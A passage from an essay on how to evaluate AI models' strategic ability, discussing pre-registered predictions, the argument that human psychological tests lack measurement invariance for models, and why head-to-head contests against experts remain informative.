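Testers also need to record their designs and predictions in advance. *Legal Is Not Good* did this, so readers can see that it predicted 10 to 50 percent of the small models' free-text answers would be invalid, when about 98 percent were. Millennium Challenge would have been harder to dispute if its organizers had written down beforehand what result would count against their concepts.

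### The objection to using human tests at all

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that most uses of human tests on AI systems start from a mistake. According to the paper, test makers calibrate a psychological test on a particular group of people, so a score from outside that group may mean something else or nothing.

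On a common personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores fall between about 2.9 and 3.7. A model that gives the same answer to every question will also score near the middle, because some questions are reverse-scored. Its scores would look like a typical person's even though it has no personality.

The argument has a precise form. Psychologists often describe a person's score on one item of a test as

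X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the ability that the test is supposed to measure, α is a starting level, λ is how strongly the ability raises the score, and ε is noise. A test is measurement invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. Without this, nobody can compare their scores as measures of the same ability.

An assessor might judge strategic ability partly by how clearly a plan is written. Among officers, clarity may be a fairly good sign of ability, because muddled thinkers tend to write muddled plans. Language models write clearly about almost anything, so the clarity of their plans may have almost no relation to their strategic ability. A high score for clarity would then be much weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a colonel.

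This objection seriously undermines several methods from earlier sections. Personality tests, interviews about time horizons and ratings of "strategic thinking" all infer a hidden quality from signs that accompany it in people. There is little reason to trust them for models unless someone revalidates them from scratch.

This objection applies much less to contests. If a model beats expert opponents in most of 150 varied scenarios, we can say that it won those games without assuming that it has a human trait. An opposing force, free play and a register of forecasts therefore remain usable despite the objection. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights into what models can do.

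The reply covers only claims about situations like those in the test. An army that gives a division to a successful brigade commander relies on long experience of how people develop, and it has no such experience with AI models. To find out whether skill in short battles predicts skill in long campaigns, testers would need to test many models on both. They would need about 29 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and successive versions from one company are probably too similar to count as fully separate models.
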